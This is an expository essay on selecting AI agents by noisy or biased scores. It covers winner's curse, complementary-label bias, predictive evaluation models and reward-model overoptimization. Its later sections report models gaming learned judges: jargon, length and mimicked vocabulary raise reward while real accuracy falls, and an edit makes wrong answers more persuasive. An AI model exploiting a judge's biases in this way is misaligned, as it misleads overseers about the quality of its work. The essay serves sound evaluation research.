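Most of these methods can allow for correlated errors, but the conditional and hybrid methods assume that we know every covariance. With 30 candidates there are 435 pairwise covariances, and 88 questions give only rough estimates of them.

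Shrinkage should use only the part of the error that candidates don't share. If they share half the error variance, leaving that half out raises the winner's corrected score from 49% to 52%. Shrinkage doesn't correct the shared part, which shifts all the candidates' scores together.

Adaptive search is a more serious problem. Later candidates can inherit lucky answers from earlier ones, so their errors no longer average zero even before the search picks a winner. A conditional method would have to account for every way the scores could have led the search to this candidate, and nobody can write that down for a language model that reads its own logs. The leaderboard bootstrap has the same limitation.

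The table gives the results for our winner, with independent errors and a runner-up at 67%.

| Method | Result | Allows correlated candidates? | Valid after adaptive search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage, true spread of 5 points | 49% (40% to 58%) | Yes, if we can estimate the shared error | No |
| Bonferroni | 33% to 100% | Yes, any correlation | Only if we count every candidate the search could have proposed |
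| Conditional | 0% to 94% | Yes, with known covariances | No |
| Hybrid | 26% to 94% | Yes, with known covariances | No |
| Locally simultaneous | About 33% to 100% | Yes | No |
| SIREN | No estimate for the winner itself | Yes | Yes, on questions the search never used |

Shrinkage gives by far the narrowest range, but only because it assumes a normal distribution of quality and a known spread. A new set of 88 complementary labels, used only to score the winner, would give a margin of about 24 points each way that would be valid after any kind of search.

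## When does a fresh check on the winner still mislead?

Scoring the winner on unused tasks removes the luck that helped it win, but not systematic error, which the same kind of oversight repeats on every new set of tasks. If that error favours some candidates over others, a fresh check can confirm the wrong winner, and using more tasks in the check only increases our confidence in that result.

### A wrong winner, confirmed

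Suppose a judge model grades free-form answers from two agents, A and B. It accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones, and B's wrong answers are more persuasive than A's.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Share of wrong answers the judge accepts | 10% | 40% |
| Expected score | 64% | 70% |

B wins selection with a lucky score of 76% on 100 tasks. It then scores about 70% on 1,000 fresh tasks, with a margin of error of 3 points. The fresh check removes the 6 points due to luck but leaves 20 points of systematic error. Scoring A on fresh tasks as well would not help, because B would probably outscore it again. If each agent gets its own random tasks, B outscores A about 82% of the time on 100 tasks and 99.8% on 1,000.

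The ranking is wrong only because the judge's error differs between the agents. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the ranking, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

### When complementary labels become biased

The score that Yin and colleagues built from rejected options is unbiased only if every wrong option is equally likely to be the rejected one. Take questions with four options and an agent with accuracy A. When the agent is wrong, let r be the probability that the expert rejects the very option it chose. The corrected score then averages

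1 − 3r(1 − A).

Uniform rejection makes r equal to 1/3, and the score then averages A. Any other r biases the score, and r can differ between agents because they make different mistakes.

Suppose each question has one tempting wrong option and two obviously wrong ones. Experts who can choose which option to reject will probably reject an obvious one, so suppose they reject the tempting option 10% of the time and each obvious one 45% of the time. The first agent is right 55% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. The second is right only 45% of the time, and 80% of its errors are the tempting option, with 10% on each of the others. For the second agent, r = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.17, so its score averages 1 − 3 × 0.17 × 0.55, or 72%.

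| Agent | True accuracy | Score if experts favour obvious options | Score if experts favour the tempting option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its errors evenly | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Usually falls for the tempting option | 45% | 72% | −9% |

(In the last column, experts reject the tempting option 80% of the time and each of the others 10%.)

The bias can also steer a search. If the experts favour obvious options, an edit that makes an agent's mistakes more plausible can raise its score from 45% to 72% without producing any more correct answers. Later candidates would build on that edit, and fresh questions with the same kind of labels would still show the gain.

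Yin and colleagues propose assigning specialists at random, which prevents people from choosing what to reject. But they list uncertain answers as an open problem, and uncertainty can bring the bias back. The specialist for the tempting option is the most likely to be unsure. If that specialist declines to answer half the time and the organisers drop those questions, the weaker agent's score averages 60%, still above the better agent's 55%.

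Overlapping fields of expertise have a similar effect. Suppose the right answer and the tempting wrong answer both fall within the field of the wrong answer's specialist, who therefore never rejects the wrong answer. The weaker agent's complementary score then rises to 84%. If the specialist instead approves the wrong answer, it enters the data as an ordinary label.

Mistaken rejections do less harm if they are random. If a share ε of the rejected options are actually right, an agent with accuracy A scores A + ε(1 − 4A) on average. With ε at 4%, agents with 45% and 55% accuracy score about 42% and 50%, so the gap narrows but the better agent still ranks first. The order can reverse if the mistakes fall on questions that only the better agent solves. If the weaker agent solves no questions that the better one misses, a reversal requires experts to reject the right answer on more than a quarter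 of the questions only the better agent solves, which is worse than rejecting options at random. If the number of questions only the weaker agent solves is half the number only the better one solves, more than an eighth is enough. Experts who share a misconception could plausibly make that many mistakes.

There is some evidence on how people choose which options to reject. In *CLImage* (2023), crowd workers picked a label that did not fit each image, and for pictures of vehicles they tended to reject animal labels. According to *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026), the workers chose from four random labels, and 3.93% of their rejections on CIFAR-10 were mistaken. Across all images, the rejections were spread fairly evenly over the classes, so a check of the totals could easily have missed the bias. Specialists may behave differently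 from ordinary people looking at simple pictures.

If we knew how often experts reject each option on each question, we could correct the bias by weighting each match between an agent's answer and the rejected option by one over that option's rejection rate. One minus the average weight over all questions, counting non-matches as zero, is an unbiased estimate of accuracy. But a match on an option that experts reject 10% of the time counts as ten matches, and for the weaker agent on 88 questions, the standard error rises from 12.4 points to 22.

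### Evaluation models that repeat their errors

Many organisations can't test a new policy before adopting it, so they train a model on past data to predict what would have happened. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this can report large gains where none exist, even when one model chooses the policy and another, trained on separate data, evaluates it. The evaluation averages

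true value + average of R(x, t) over the choices made,

where R(x, t) is the evaluation model's error for person x and option t. If R is only noise from a limited sample, the second model's noise is unrelated to the first model's choices and averages zero. If R comes from the form of the model, both models are too optimistic in the same places, and the policy has already sought out those places.

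In one example, an outcome rises steadily as a dose increases from 0 to 0.95, then drops to zero at the full dose of 1. A straight line through the origin fits the data well, with a typical error of 13% of the maximum outcome. Choosing the dose with the highest predicted outcome means choosing the full dose, where the line predicts 97.5% of the maximum but the true outcome is zero. This happens even with unlimited data, so splitting the data and fitting a line to each half gives the same line both times.

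More flexible models need regularisation, which steadies their estimates but can bias them in a repeatable way. In a second example, there are two cities, and nearly all past refugees went to one of them, so the data barely show whether a personal trait helps people find work everywhere or only in that city. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, splits the effect between the two explanations. The estimates therefore show a benefit from matching people to cities even if the city makes no difference.

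Bastani and colleagues also simulated the placement of refugees in 43 US locations. Employment depended on the person and on the location but not on how the two were matched, so with every location full, no assignment could change the expected employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and optimised the placement of another 1,000. When they evaluated the placements with the method from a well-known 2018 study, they found false gains of around 60%, comparable to the gains of 22% to 75% in published work. Retraining the evaluation models on resampled data still left large false gains for two of the three model types they tried. For the third, it removed most of the bias in this simulation but not in others.

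An unbiased alternative uses only the refugees whose actual location matches the proposed one, and divides each outcome by the probability of that placement. This is the same kind of correction as dividing by rejection rates, and it is noisy for the same reason. If all the locations were equally large, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would match. The resulting estimate was too noisy to show that the gain was false.

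The practice is common. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from optimised decisions, 53 evaluated the decisions with a predictive model, and 35 of those had used the same model to choose them. The simulation doesn't show that refugee matching fails in practice. After seeing the critique, the team behind the 2018 study produced new estimates, which don't rely on a predictive model, to support its claim of real gains.

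### Cheap early scores

A search can also go wrong if it measures the right thing too early. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) compared ways of finding programs that alter training images, such as by cropping or recolouring them, to help an image classifier learn better. They scored every program by the classifier's accuracy after one pass through the training data, then retrained with the top ten from each search method for 20 passes.

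On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the early scores predicted the final accuracies well, with a rank correlation of 0.76. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a ResNet classifier, the correlation was close to zero. Across the five search methods on CIFAR-10, those with higher average early scores tended to have lower average final accuracies (a correlation of −0.60). Brute-force search over 6,000 programs had the highest average early score and the lowest average final accuracy.

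Shrestha and colleagues attribute this reversal to picking the maximum of thousands of noisy scores. That probably contributes, but I think a systematic error explains more of it. The early scores were quite repeatable, with a correlation of 0.85 between one-pass scores from two different classifiers across the 6,000 programs. Strong alterations slow learning at first and may improve accuracy later, so a one-pass test penalises them every time. After one pass, TrivialAugment, a standard method that alters each image at random, scored 47%, compared with 58% for unaltered images. After 20 passes, it scored 80%, compared with 77%.

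On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning a language model on pairs of programs ranked by early score raised its best early result from 16% to 25% but lowered its best final accuracy from 58% to 49%. All of these results come from single training runs, and the reversal is based on only five methods, so the near-zero correlations across about 40 programs are stronger evidence.

### Optimising against a learned judge

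Training a language model against a reward model optimises a score much harder than picking one of 30 agents does. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

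A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), gives their formula for the gold score as

d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. With natural logarithms, the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone by the time d is 2.7 times as large. The same formula also fitted training methods that have no separate reward model.

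Newer experiments show the same pattern with language models as judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to satisfy lists of criteria for medical answers, using a weaker judge model to decide which criteria each answer met. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company graded the model's answers to separate test questions. The stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the weaker judge's scores on the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell 21.5 points from their peak. Randomly leaving out about half of the criteria in each training step reduced that fall to 16.4 points.

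In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while its reward rose. By the end of training, 141 answers on a set of 320 questions had changed from right to wrong, and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer and used more legal jargon.

Independent, well-behaved noise with a mean of zero doesn't produce such a decline, because in the normal model the real lead keeps growing with the measured lead. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reach a similar result for rewards learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers. If the true qualities are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most

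σ√(2 × min{d², log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This limit rises in proportion to d and then goes flat, because the comparisons contain only so much information about which answers are good. They also construct a case in which the optimised model stays within a constant factor of the limit however large d becomes. Its score for each answer is the answer's expected quality given the comparisons, so choosing higher scores can't lower expected quality.

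Real quality can decline when the judge's errors depend on what the optimisation produces. Suppose the easy improvements are used up, and each remaining edit adds 3 points of polish that the judge mistakes for quality but removes 1 point of real quality. Each edit then raises the score by 2 points and makes the answer worse. Heavy-tailed errors can also cause losses, as some of the earlier constructions showed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* summarises theoretical work in which quality under a flawed score can rise and then fall, improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

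An agent search with 30 candidates may never reach the point of decline, but a single edit can still exploit a judge. The same paper cites a prompt search in which one change raised a score for the agent's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking vocabulary, without making the agent more precise at identifying defects.

### What can expose a systematic error?

The most direct check is to have stronger experts judge a small random sample of answers from both the winner and its rivals. In the example with agents A and B, experts reviewing 50 accepted answers from each would overturn about 3 of A's and 14 of B's. Combining those 100 judgements with the judge's scores on 1,000 tasks per agent would put A ahead by about 10 points, with a standard error of 5. That would cast serious doubt on B's win but not settle which agent is better. Reviewing only accepted answers would also miss correct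 answers that the judge rejects, and no sample would reveal mistakes that the experts share with the judge.

Many of the tasks that complementary labels are meant for have no such expert. The organisers could instead ask all four specialists about each question, which would take 200 judgements for fifty questions. Exactly one specialist should say yes to each. Two yeses suggest that their fields overlap, and none suggests that a specialist wrongly rejected the right option. The check would miss cases where the right option's specialist wrongly says no and another wrongly says yes.

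A second kind of oversight helps if its errors differ from those of the first. Yang and colleagues ran a stronger judge only periodically because it cost 20 times as much per token as the cheap one. They look for the two scores moving in opposite directions and don't interpret the size of the gap, since either judge could be harsh or lenient. A fixed bias in either judge can't make the scores diverge this way, but errors that change as the model changes could, so they also examined which criteria the cheap judge wrongly marked as met. If the same exploit inflates both judges' scores, the scores rise together and the comparison misses the problem. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a second model is a weaker check than a different kind of evidence, such as running the code or observing what happens to users.

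We can use tasks with known answers to test the oversight itself. In the refugee simulation, for example, the true gain is zero, so any reported gain must be an error. For an agent search, we could take one set of answers, rewrite half of them in a more confident style without changing their content, and see whether the judge scores them higher. This takes some work to set up but little expert time, and we can repeat it whenever the judge changes. Such tests find only the biases someone thought to test for. Tasks with known answers also tend to be easier than the ones that need weak oversight, so a judge that is accurate on them may still be badly biased on the tasks that need it.
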